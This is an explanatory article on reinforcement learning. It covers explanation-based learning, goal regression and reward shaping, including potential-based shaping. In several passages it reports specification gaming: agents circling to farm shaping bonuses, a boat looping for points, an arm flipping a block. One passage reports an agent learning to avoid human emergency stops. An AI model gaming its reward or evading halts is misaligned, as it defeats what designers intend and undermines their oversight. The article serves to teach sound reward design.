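# Reward shaping with domain explanations in reinforcement learning

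## Generalising from one explained success

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting, collecting rewards and adjusting its policy, the rule that assigns an action to every state. When the reward is sparse, for example given only at the goal, the first success may take thousands of attempts, and an ordinary learner then learns very little from it. One remedy is to add rewards along the way. Explanation-based learning instead keeps the reward unchanged and uses a domain theory, a formal description of what each action requires and what it changes, to work out why an episode (one attempt at the task) succeeded. It then credits every state to which the same reasons apply. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) gave the approach its first general framework in *Explanation-Based Generalization*. DeJong and Mooney (1986) replied in the same journal, in *Explanation-Based Learning*, that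 the framework missed parts of what their own group was building. Laud and DeJong later turned explanations into added rewards, and other designers did the same with symbolic plans, but in the original method the explanation affects only how widely a success is generalised.

### Regressing a goal through a plan

Consider a task with two rooms and a locked door between them. The agent starts somewhere in the first room, the key lies somewhere else in it, and the only reward, of 1, comes when the agent steps through the door. After much wandering the agent succeeds. The part of the episode that mattered has five actions: walk to the key, pick it up, walk to the door, unlock it, step through. (Let "walk" move the agent between any two squares of the first room.)

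The learner now works backwards through those actions. The procedure is called goal regression, and Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, write its basic step in one line:

regr(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

Here g is the set of facts that must hold after action a. Regression removes from g the facts that a adds, then inserts the preconditions of a. The result is the weakest precondition, the set of facts that must hold before a. The step is legal only if a adds something in g and deletes nothing in g. *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection* (2012) sets out a logical version in which the regressed formula holds before the action if and only if the original formula holds after it, so the condition contains nothing unnecessary.

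Regression starts with the single fact that the agent is beyond the door. Five regressions give five regions of states. The values use a discount factor γ of 0.9, which shrinks the reward by a tenth for each further step of delay.

| Action, last to first | What must hold before it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Step through | Agent at the door, door open | 1 |
| Unlock | Agent at the door, key in hand | 0.9 |
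| Walk to the door | Agent in the first room, key in hand | 0.81 |
| Pick up the key | Agent on the key's square | 0.73 |
| Walk to the key | Agent and key both in the first room | 0.66 |

The table includes one operation that the formula does not. Regression yields "the agent is on square 14 and holds the key", because this agent picked up the key on square 14. Nothing in the theory of walking depends on the number 14, so the learner replaces it with a variable, which planning researchers call lifting. The table omits the colour of the walls because no action in the plan needs it. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, where a robot must bring a cake into a kitchen, a dog in the kitchen is left out for the same reason.

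Suppose the first room has 50 squares. The last row then covers about 2,450 combinations of agent position and key position, each with a value of at least 0.66. A learner that keeps a table with one entry per state fills in five entries from the same episode if it processes the episode in reverse. If it updates as it goes, it fills in only one, because the values of the intermediate states were still zero when it passed through them.

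The five regions leave a gap. If the door is already open and the key is gone from the first room, an agent without the key matches none of them unless it is standing at the door. Regressing the first row through "walk" would fill the gap, but "walk" did not occur at that point in the episode. A single explanation covers one plan from many starting points. Covering other plans requires more explanations or an algorithm that regresses every region through every action.

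### Giving the regions a value

The last column of the table is a later addition. Classical explanation-based systems stored only the condition and the action, with no number. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes the same limitation in goal regression generally, since the regions it computes record only that a certain choice of actions can reach the goal. They do not give each state's expected return, the average discounted total of the rewards that follow it, as a value function does.

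The omission matters when the first successful solution is inefficient. Dietterich and Flann (1995), in *Explanation-Based Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, and at greater length in their 1997 journal version, illustrate this with LEX2, an early program that learned to solve integrals. From one solved example, LEX2 could infer that it should move the constant k outside the integral sign in any expression of the form ∫kxⁿdx, with n not equal to −1. The rule is valid, but for ∫0x dx it is less efficient than other available steps. Most explanation-based systems still apply a learned rule wherever it matches. They assign no value to either route, so they cannot detect that a second one is better.

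Reinforcement learning has the opposite profile. Its basic step, the Bellman backup, carries value from a state to the state before it. When actions are deterministic, a simplified form is enough:

f(s) ← max { f(s), R(s, a) + f(s′) }

where s′ is the state that action a leads to and R is the reward for the step. Repeat this often enough in every state and f converges to the optimal value function, however bad the early episodes were. The price is that each backup concerns a single state.

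Dietterich and Flann argued that reinforcement learning and explanation-based learning are essentially the same process. Both send information backward from the goal through the actions, but reinforcement learning does so state by state and explanation-based learning does so region by region. This makes them fairly easy to combine, and the result is Explanation-Based Reinforcement Learning. In the offline form, the algorithm keeps a queue of regions ordered by value, starting with the goal region. It takes the best region off the queue and, for every available action, computes the set of states from which that action leads into the region. Each resulting region gets the old region's value minus the cost of the action. If that improves on the stored value of any state inside it, the algorithm keeps the region and adds it to the queue. Where regions overlap, a state takes the highest of their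 values. An online form does the same backups along the path of each episode, starting with the last action.

The method differs very little from classical explanation-based learning, which also stacks its regions, but in order of discovery. That order is right within one episode, since regions nearer the goal come first. In an example from Dietterich and Flann, the classical method reduces a six-move path that begins with a pointless step out and back to two moves. Across episodes the order is wrong, because regions learned later go underneath earlier ones even when they are better.

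### What the regions bought

The main test was a maze of 17 rows and 22 columns with six goal cells and 16 actions. Some actions moved one step, with a penalty of 1. Others moved until they hit a wall (penalty 3) or followed a wall to its end (penalty 5). Dietterich and Flann call these long moves funnels because many starting cells lead to one stopping cell, so regressing even a single cell through them yields a whole strip. They counted backups for the offline algorithms in both the maze and a chess endgame of king against king and rook.

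| Problem | Backups, state by state | Backups, region by region |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 17 × 22 | 3,156 | 452 |
| Random maze, 100 × 100 | 83,968 | 12,525 |
| First maze, each cell split into 100 | 300,840 | 1,367 |
| Rook endgame | 706,584 | 13,619 |

The second and third rows show when the advantage grows. A bigger maze with the same wall density leaves it unchanged, at a factor of about seven. Dividing the original maze into finer cells, with the walls in place, raises it to 220. The average number of states in a region, ρ, predicts the gain. It is 5.27 in the original maze, about 5.2 in the large random one, and 145.5 in the finely divided one. Regions help when the state description is much finer than the distinctions that matter for action. They help in the key-and-door task because the agent's exact square hardly matters.

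Another cause of the chess result is that three regions described all 18,704 goal positions in the endgame, while the state-based algorithm had to process them one at a time. Finding the 54 positions that lose in two moves by either side took 114,251 backups with the state-based algorithm and 254 with regions.

For the online comparison, Dietterich and Flann ran each method 30 times from random starting cells. The combined method reached optimal performance much sooner than state-by-state reinforcement learning. Classical explanation-based learning levelled off at a poor policy, whose quality depended heavily on luck in the first few episodes. It did so even though it had the advantage of searching ten times from each start and learning only from the best path.

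All these figures count backups, and a region backup takes more computation than a state backup. Dietterich and Flann did not measure running time because their code was a prototype. They estimated that inserting a rectangle takes time of order log³(n/ρ) + ρ log²(n/ρ), where n is the number of states. This is tolerable in a two-dimensional maze, but the exponent on the logarithm grows with the number of dimensions, and they conceded that the time may be prohibitive in discrete spaces with many dimensions. Explanation-based systems had already run into this as the "utility problem", in which checking a large stock of rules against each new state takes more time than the rules save. One workaround is to store fewer rules and use a default policy elsewhere, which gives up the guarantee of an optimal policy.

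### When actions misfire

Random action outcomes hurt the method more than problem size does. If an action has two possible results, the learner must find the states that lead to each, weight the values by the probabilities, and intersect the two sets of regions, which makes the regions smaller each time. Dietterich and Flann's first stochastic algorithm split its regions into such small pieces that they replaced it. The new version first built regions as if each action always had its most likely outcome, then corrected the values to account for chance.

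Even so, the advantage depended on the kind of randomness. They made the chosen move fail one time in five. When a failed move went in the opposite direction, ρ was 2.49. When it went off at right angles, ρ fell to 1.24, barely better than using single states. They attribute this drop to sideways slips making both coordinates relevant where only one was before. When the distance travelled was random, which is the typical case in robotics, every region shrank to one state and the advantage disappeared. They expected most real errors to do less harm, since a steering mistake, for example, does not change where the driver's office is. That is plausible, but they did not test it outside the maze.

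Regression can be extended to stochastic actions. *Approximate Linear Programming for First-order MDPs* (2012) describes symbolic dynamic programming as the counterpart of goal regression for these actions, with whole value functions in place of goals. The drawback is that it divides the value function into too many pieces.

A wrong domain theory is worse than a noisy one. Suppose the theory omits the fact that unlocking the door requires the key. Regression then assigns a value of 0.9 to every state in which the agent is at the door, so the agent goes there without the key. A missing precondition always makes regions too large. Dietterich and Flann recognised that correct models are readily available when actions manipulate data inside a computer, but hard to get for robots and factories. They suggested using regions where a model exists and ordinary model-free learning elsewhere, or learning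 the missing parts of the theory from experience. They reported no experiments on either approach.

### Learned models and slopes

A few years earlier, Mitchell and Thrun's *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control* had already dropped the assumption of a correct theory. Their method, presented in 1992, replaces the hand-written rules with neural networks, one per action, each of which learns from experience to predict the next state from the current one. Logical conditions can't be regressed through such a network, but the network is differentiable, so its derivatives show how the predicted state would change if the current state changed slightly. Explanation-based neural network learning relies on these derivatives and follows three steps after each episode.

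First it explains. The action models run along the recorded episode and predict each state from the one before, up to the final reward. Then it analyses: the chain rule gives the derivative of that reward with respect to every feature of every earlier state. For an episode of three actions, the slope at the first state is

∇Q(s₁, a₁) = M₃′(s₃) · M₂′(s₂) · M₁′(s₁)

where Q(s, a) is the return to expect from action a in state s, and Mₖ′ is the derivative of the model for the k-th action. (The last model also predicts the reward.) Finally it learns, by fitting Q to the observed values and to these slopes together. Three points on a curve are compatible with many curves. Three points with the tangent at each leave much less room.

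A slope of zero indicates that a feature made no difference, as does a fact's being dropped during regression. The correspondence is loose, because a slope describes only the immediate surroundings of one state, while a regressed region may include thousands of states. A yes-or-no fact like holding the key also has no natural slope. Mitchell and Thrun listed the extension to logical descriptions and highly random environments among their open questions.

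The models are only approximate, so their slopes can mislead. Mitchell and Thrun weight the slopes by how well the models predicted the observed episode. For each step, they subtract the normalised prediction error from one, then multiply the results from the given state to the end of the episode. If every prediction is 90% accurate, the slope five steps from the end gets a weight of 0.59. If the models predict very poorly, the weights are near zero and the method reduces to ordinary learning from values. The weighting is a heuristic, as they acknowledged, because a model can predict a state well and still have the wrong slope there.

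They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle, using nine sets of action models of different quality. The poorest set was trained on 5 examples per action and the best on 8,192. Better models gave faster learning, and the poorest did about as well as no models. Runs without the confidence weight showed that this gradual decline depended heavily on the weight. The results were averages over three runs in a simulation with no randomness or sensor noise. Thrun and Mitchell (1993), in *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning*, reported the same pattern on a simulated robot task, where the method needed fewer examples than standard learning and tolerated weak theories.

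*A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control* (Thrun, 1994) then used a real robot, Xavier, a wheeled machine at Carnegie Mellon University with 24 sonar sensors, a laser range finder and a camera. Xavier had to reach a marked object in a laboratory, choosing one of seven movements every three seconds. The reward was sparse: 100 for stopping at the marker, −100 for losing sight of it, and zero otherwise. With the marker in a fixed place, Xavier learned the task in fewer than 19 episodes with action models and fewer than 24 without. With the marker in arbitrary places, it needed fewer than 25 episodes with action models and fewer than 35 without. Learning took under ten minutes of operation.

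Those savings are modest, and they leave out the data used to train the models themselves, which by the end came to 3,000 examples from about 700 episodes. Thrun noted that nearly all of that data was a by-product of other experiments. Even so, on a single task the models need more data than they save. He argued that a robot faces many tasks in its life and can reuse the same models in each, but he had not yet tried this with multiple tasks. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Thrun, after training, moved the marker or blocked the way with large obstacles that the robot had never met. Xavier reached the marker more than 90% of the time if it had learned with the models, and consistently failed if it had learned without them. An explanation should produce this kind of policy, one that depends on the features that matter. However, the evidence is limited to seven learning experiments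 with one robot in one laboratory.

### Regression with newer tools

Recent work in planning and robotics uses goal regression again, mostly outside reinforcement learning. MOOSE, the planner of Chen and colleagues, solves small training problems optimally, one goal at a time, and regresses each goal through its plan. It then lifts the results into rules and ranks each rule by the number of steps left to the goal. This ranking is effectively a value function, and it prevents the mistake that the classical systems made. MOOSE treats a state as a database and a rule as a query, so ordinary database software can do the matching. It solved every test problem in eight classical and four numeric planning domains, except for one logistics problem that two of its five training runs failed to solve. Rival planners solved over 20% fewer problems.

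The guarantee behind MOOSE is narrower than those results suggest. It requires goals that the planner can achieve one after another in any order, and it may need an exponentially large set of training problems. Chen and colleagues checked the first condition on 38 domains from past planning competitions. In 13 of them, every plan found by solving the goals greedily in random order was valid. Across all 38 domains, about half the plans were valid.

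*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to robot control in a system called BISON. BISON translates recorded demonstrations into symbolic steps and regresses the goal through them, covering every possible outcome of an uncertain action. A small neural network then learns the movements that carry out each symbolic step. From 200 demonstrations per environment, all with three objects, BISON solved on average 79% of simulated manipulation problems with one to ten objects. The symbolic rules on their own handled 10,000 objects in under a minute. Failures often came from the learned movements, when the arm drifted into situations the demonstrations had not shown.

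BISON still needs a list of symbolic actions with their preconditions and effects, and a function that extracts the symbolic facts from the robot's observations. A person can write the list, or a learned model can supply both. *Regression Planning Networks* (2019) replaces the list with a network that takes the current scene and predicts which conditions must hold before a given goal, then which must hold before those. Nobody has to write a theory, but the problem of the forgotten key returns. If the network omits a precondition, the region it produces is too large, and there is no written rule in which a person could spot the omission.

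These learners also need a success to explain. MOOSE gets its successes from an optimal planner and BISON from demonstrations. Dietterich and Flann's online learner found its own, in a maze of a few hundred cells where random movement eventually reaches the goal. They acknowledged that backing values up by region helps little more than backing them up by state when the search space is so large that any route to the goal is hard to find. In *Hierarchical Explanation-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Tadepalli and Dietterich (1997) addressed this problem by splitting the task at its subgoals, the intermediate conditions that a solution passes through, so that the learner could explain a short success at each. In some sequential tasks, this method yielded optimal policies even when the subgoals interfered weakly with one another. It converged faster still when a planner could already achieve the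 individual subgoals.

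## How an added reward changes the optimal policy

When successes are too rare to explain, designers usually add a shaping reward F to the native reward R, which defines the task. The agent then maximises R + F, so it treats F as part of the objective even if the designers meant it only as advice. If a policy that never reaches the goal collects a larger total than every policy that does, the optimal policy never reaches the goal, and an agent that learns perfectly will adopt that policy.

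### A bonus for going the right way

In a task with three states, the agent starts at A, and its only move leads to B. From B it can go back to A or enter the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer knows that the agent must go through B to reach the goal, and therefore adds a bonus b to every move from A to B.

An agent that finishes directly gets b at once and the 10 one step later, which is worth b + 0.9 × 10 = b + 9. An agent that goes back and forth for ever gets b on every second step:

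b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b / (1 − 0.81) = b / 0.19

Looping is better than finishing once the added reward b exceeds about 2.11. At b = 3, looping is worth 15.79 and finishing is worth 12. At b = 2, looping is worth 10.53 and finishing is worth 11, so finishing is better. The advice that B is on the way is true at both values of b.

The threshold also depends on how far ahead the agent looks, and in general equals 10(1 − γ²)/γ. When γ is 0.99, it falls to 0.20 because distant bonuses count for more. A designer who tests a bonus of 1 with γ at 0.9 will find it harmless, but the same bonus becomes harmful if the designer later raises γ to 0.99 for a longer task.

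*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known real case, in which an agent was trained to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal and not punished for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each circle it earned the bonus while approaching the goal and received no penalty while moving away. Randløv and Alstrøm remarked that their reward function rewarded this behaviour, in a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

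Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave the standard diagnosis of such failures in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. In one of their cases, the designers of a soccer robot supplemented its native reward for scoring with a reward for getting the ball. In Parr's version, in *Shaping* (2024), the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. Ng and his co-authors traced these bugs to shaping rewards that are not differences in a potential function, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when shaping rewards are such differences, no policy can raise its return by looping.

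In a later example from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The optimal policy was then to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly, without finishing the race.

### Changed optimum or failed learning

An agent may circle even when the optimal policy has not changed. At b = 2 in the three-state task, a learner that has never entered the goal has received no reward except the bonus. It will go back and forth until random exploration takes it through the goal, so more training fixes the problem. At b = 3, more training makes the problem worse, because even an agent that finds the goal early will later learn to stay out of it.

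In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues observed this decline in a simplified version of the bicycle problem. Their agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid to the opposite corner, and it received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, its performance got worse with time as it discovered the loop. With their γ of 0.99, an agent one square from the goal can collect a discounted total of about 50 by stepping away and back forever, so entering the goal is better only if the goal's reward is at least about 49.

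A change in the optimal policy can also go unnoticed. In a second experiment by the same group, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart and earned a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning. Collecting the bonus endlessly does little harm here because the task is to keep going as long as possible, and the naive bonus did less badly than on the grid. But holding the pole exactly upright, which is clearly optimal under the native reward, earns no bonus, so under the shaped reward it is better to let the pole wobble.

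In the opposite case, the optimal policy is sound but the learner fails to reach it. A heavy penalty for collisions may leave a self-driving car parked, because at its current skill every trip ends in a crash. Driving well is still the best policy, but the car never gets enough practice to learn it. Similarly, *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that shaping can slow learning arbitrarily if it steers exploration away from productive states, even when it provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

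A designer can distinguish a faulty reward from a failure of learning by testing the reward without the learner. For a small task, value iteration computes the optimal policy from a full model of the task. For a large one, the designer can write down a good trajectory and a bad one and add up the rewards along each. If the bad trajectory has the higher total, the reward is at fault.

### Changes that need no loop

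Suppose that every step in the three-state task earns a bonus c, in place of the bonus for reaching B. Staying in the task forever is worth c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c, and entering the goal from B is worth c + 10. Once c exceeds 1.11, the agent should never finish. Standing still would earn it just as much, if the task allowed it. In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the rider earns a bonus of this kind for keeping its balance. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the rider may do best not to turn.

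*HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training robots to walk and move from human motion, still uses a constant reward at every time step to discourage the robot from ending episodes early. This bonus suits locomotion, where an early end usually means a fall. It conflicts with tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, because the agent earns more of the bonus by delaying the finish.

A designer who wants the agent to hurry may instead penalise each step. Suppose the goal is 20 moves away and gives a reward of 10, while a pit next to the start ends the episode with no reward. With γ at 0.9, the goal reward is worth only 1.35 from the start, so a penalty of 0.18 per step is enough to make jumping into the pit optimal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias, which comes from positive rewards, and termination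 bias, which comes from negative ones. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that termination bias is a danger wherever an episode can end in several ways, since heavy penalties favour the shortest path to any ending.

These biases can make an algorithm look better than it is, as well as make it fail. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes one in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third, which ends the episode. One version gives a reward of +1 per step and the other −1. An algorithm with a bias towards ending early does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version, so someone who ran only the −1 version would conclude that the algorithm works.

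*RLVP* (2026), which combines penalties along an agent's path with a reward for the outcome, warns against penalising unproductive steps, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid the penalties is to take no steps at all. In its experiments, agents trained on a penalty without the outcome reward never succeeded on any random seed.

Even changing when episodes end can act like adding a reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could halt the agent with an emergency stop. In one version, a halt ended the episode and the added reward was always zero. The policy still learned to avoid halts above all else, and its success rate collapsed, because a stopped agent loses everything it could have earned later. The researchers' solution was to keep counting the value of the state in which the halt occurred.

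A bonus that the agent can collect only once prevents loops and endless stalling. It can still favour a worse route, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) cautions about one-time milestone bonuses. In the locked-door example, stepping through the door gives a reward of 1. Suppose the designer adds a bonus k for picking up the key, but the door is already open and the agent is standing in front of it. Stepping through immediately is worth 1. Fetching the key first delays that reward by three moves and is worth 0.9k + 0.73, so the useless detour is optimal once k exceeds 0.30. The designer explained that the agent needs the key because the door is locked, but the agent gets the bonus even when the door is open.

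### How often designers get it wrong

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) audited the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. It examined ten of these in detail, mostly through correspondence with their authors, because only one of the ten papers described its task completely. The totals below differ because some checks applied only to part of the sample.

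| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Papers whose rewards clearly included shaping | 13 of 19 |
| Shaped rewards, among those examined in detail, that the paper explicitly separated from the native reward | 0 of 8 |
| Rewards under which crashing halfway earns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Rewards that require safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's | 0 of 9 |
| Teams that tuned the reward by trial and error, among those that described their process | 8 of 8 |

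The shaping terms included bonuses for keeping to the middle of the lane, steering straight and passing other cars. Each is reasonable advice but has exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One team reported this kind of problem with its racing car, which always tried to stay in the centre of the track and so missed the best line.

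The finding about crashes is the most alarming, but it compares only two particular drives. It does not show that crashing is optimal, because a completed trip may earn more than either. The comparison matters when the car might not complete the trip. Knox and his co-authors estimate that a driver that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds would be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine rewards. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where road safety is not the standard.) The comparison also does not isolate the effect of shaping, since a collision penalty that is too small is a fault in the native reward. Without a separate native reward, the audit cannot establish how many of the 13 shaped rewards changed the optimal policy. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the complaint that driving research gives reward design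 too little attention.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) avoids that difficulty with a controlled study that fixes the true aim in advance. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning had an hour to design a reward function for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

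Booth and her co-authors then used value iteration to find the optimal policy for each submitted reward, and compared its score with that of the optimal policy for the native reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, the optimal policies for 25 of the 30 rewards scored as well as the native reward's. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, and the other 16 rewards (53%) made a worse policy optimal. All but one of the participants had shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the native reward alone.

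Most of the errors came from treating the reward as a ranking of how good each state was. Of the participants, 83% chose their numbers this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The optimal policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent earns 0.3 on every step there, and walking to the food risks becoming thirsty as well as hungry, at −1 per step. Another participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

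Booth and her co-authors also found a problem that affects learning rather than the optimal policy. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computation, the team ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed while learning from them. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Changing γ can change the optimal policy, as in the three-state task, but the correlation was still only 0.11 when the team changed the learning rate, which cannot affect the optimal policy. A reward that trains one agent well may therefore train another badly, even when the optimal policy is the same.

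The participants were mostly graduate students working on one toy problem. Professional designers have more time, but their rewards usually have many more than four numbers, so it is hard to say whether the 53% would be higher or lower for them.

### When the native reward is itself a proxy

The native reward is often only a stand-in for what designers want, so the policy that is optimal for it may not be the one they would choose. A reward for arriving, for instance, ignores passengers' comfort. If advice changes the optimal policy, the new policy may be closer to what the designers want.

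An added reward sometimes should change the optimal policy. Krakovna and her co-authors describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. Any repair to that reward has to change the optimal policy. Experience in robotics also gives some support to using added rewards that may change the optimal policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning on robots have relied on direct shaping, which does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

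Whether the defence works depends on what the added term measures. Knox and colleagues distinguish outcomes that people care about from behaviour that usually accompanies them. Fuel cost and collisions are outcomes people care about, so with the right weights a policy that trades one against the other is better overall. Passenger comfort is another such outcome, so a term for it belongs in the native reward and the defence holds. Distance from the centre of the lane matters only as a sign of good driving, and a car can improve on it while driving worse. The defence does not hold for the circling bicycle, or for the food-and-water study, where the score was the real aim by construction and all 16 changed optima were worse.

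A designer who relies on this defence has to show by some independent measure that the new optimum is better, because the behaviour seen so far is not enough evidence. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward can have a low error on its test data and still produce a policy far worse than the best available, because optimisation takes the agent into situations that the data did not represent. A sufficiently low error does guarantee a good policy, but designers seldom measure the error of a bonus they chose by hand. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger learning algorithm may also find an exploit that a weaker one missed. The successes in robotics therefore show only that those rewards worked with those learners, not that their optimal policies are acceptable. Knox and his co-authors recommend defining the native and shaping rewards separately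 and reporting the return from each, so that readers can at least see when one rises while the other falls.

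## Potential-based shaping and the limits of its guarantee

A bonus for moving from A to B creates a loop because going back to A costs nothing. The remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999 is to charge for the way back. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the more promising the state looks. On every move from s to s′ the agent then receives the shaping reward

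F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Ng and his co-authors proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, a property known as policy invariance. It holds whatever numbers the designer picks for Φ, sensible or absurd, so it is no evidence that a particular potential will help.

### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

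[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Φ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times multiplied by γ, so it drops out. So does Φ(s₂), and every later potential except the last. After T steps the sum has collapsed, like a telescope, to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded and the task never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The cancellation holds along each trajectory, so randomness in the environment doesn't affect it. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the physical analogy behind the name, in which the energy needed to climb from one point to another depends on the two heights and not on the path.

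In the three-state task, let Φ(B) be 3 and let every other potential be zero, with γ at 0.9 as before.

| Move | Native reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.7 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 |
| B to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 7 |

A round trip from A is worth 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0, however often the agent repeats it. Finishing directly is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, exactly what it was worth with no shaping at all. (With a plain bonus of 3, looping beat finishing.)

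The γ in the formula is easy to forget, but the guarantee depends on it. If the designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward instead, each round trip yields a net gain of a tenth of Φ(B). At Φ(B) = 3 this gain is too small to change the optimal policy, but once Φ(B) exceeds about 21, looping is again optimal.

The theorem also has a proof that works on action values, which Klassen sets out step by step. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

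Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with R + F as its reward and Q* − Φ in the place of Q*. The equation has only one solution, so the optimal values of the shaped task are

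Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, and the best action stays best. At B, entering the goal is worth 10 under the native reward and going back is worth 8.1. Under the shaped reward they are worth 7 and 5.1, so the gap is still 1.9. The same identity holds for the values of any policy. A policy that falls short of the optimum under one reward therefore falls short by the same amount under the other, which is useful because real training rarely reaches the optimum.

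### Whether any other form is safe

The 1999 paper also proved a converse. If F does not come from a potential, adding it makes a worse policy optimal in some environment with some native reward, so F is not safe without further knowledge of the task.

To see why, suppose two routes start in the same state and F adds 1 more in total along the left route than along the right. If the native reward makes the right route better by 0.5, the right route is optimal, but adding F makes the left route better by 0.5. An additive reward can avoid such a reversal, whatever the native reward, only if its total is the same along all routes from a given state. Jenner and colleagues show that any reward with this property must come from a potential.

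The converse does not imply that other bonuses are harmful in every task. For example, a bonus of 2 for reaching B did not change the optimal policy of the three-state task.

Designers usually know something about their environment, for instance that a wall separates two squares or that a robot cannot jump diagonally. Jenner and colleagues represent such partial knowledge as a graph of the transitions that might be possible. Even with this knowledge, potential-based shaping is the only additive reward that is safe in every environment that fits the graph, provided the graph meets certain conditions. They note that other researchers have found wider classes of harmless changes to the reward, each for a restricted set of environments.

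### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave the result that best explains what a potential does to a learner. He considered Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and, after each step, changes one entry in proportion to the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Give one learner a table of zeros and add shaping rewards to its experience. Give another learner no shaping rewards, but fill its table with Φ(s) at the start. Suppose both go through the same experiences, and that up to now their tables have changed by the same amounts, written Δ. The shaped learner's next error is

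r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Δ(s′, a′) − Δ(s, a)

The other learner has no F in its reward, but its table adds γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s) to its error, so both learners have the same error. The two tables therefore change by the same amount again, and by induction they always do. They differ only by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Standard ways of choosing actions, such as taking the best one with an occasional random move, depend only on differences between the actions' values, so the two learners behave alike.

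For a tabular learner, a fixed potential acts as a first guess at the value of each state, which experience gradually overwrites. This gives another explanation of the theorem, because Q-learning converges to the right values from any starting table if it explores enough. Shaping helps because an agent with a blank table has no reason to prefer one direction over another before its first success, and the guess gives it a reason.

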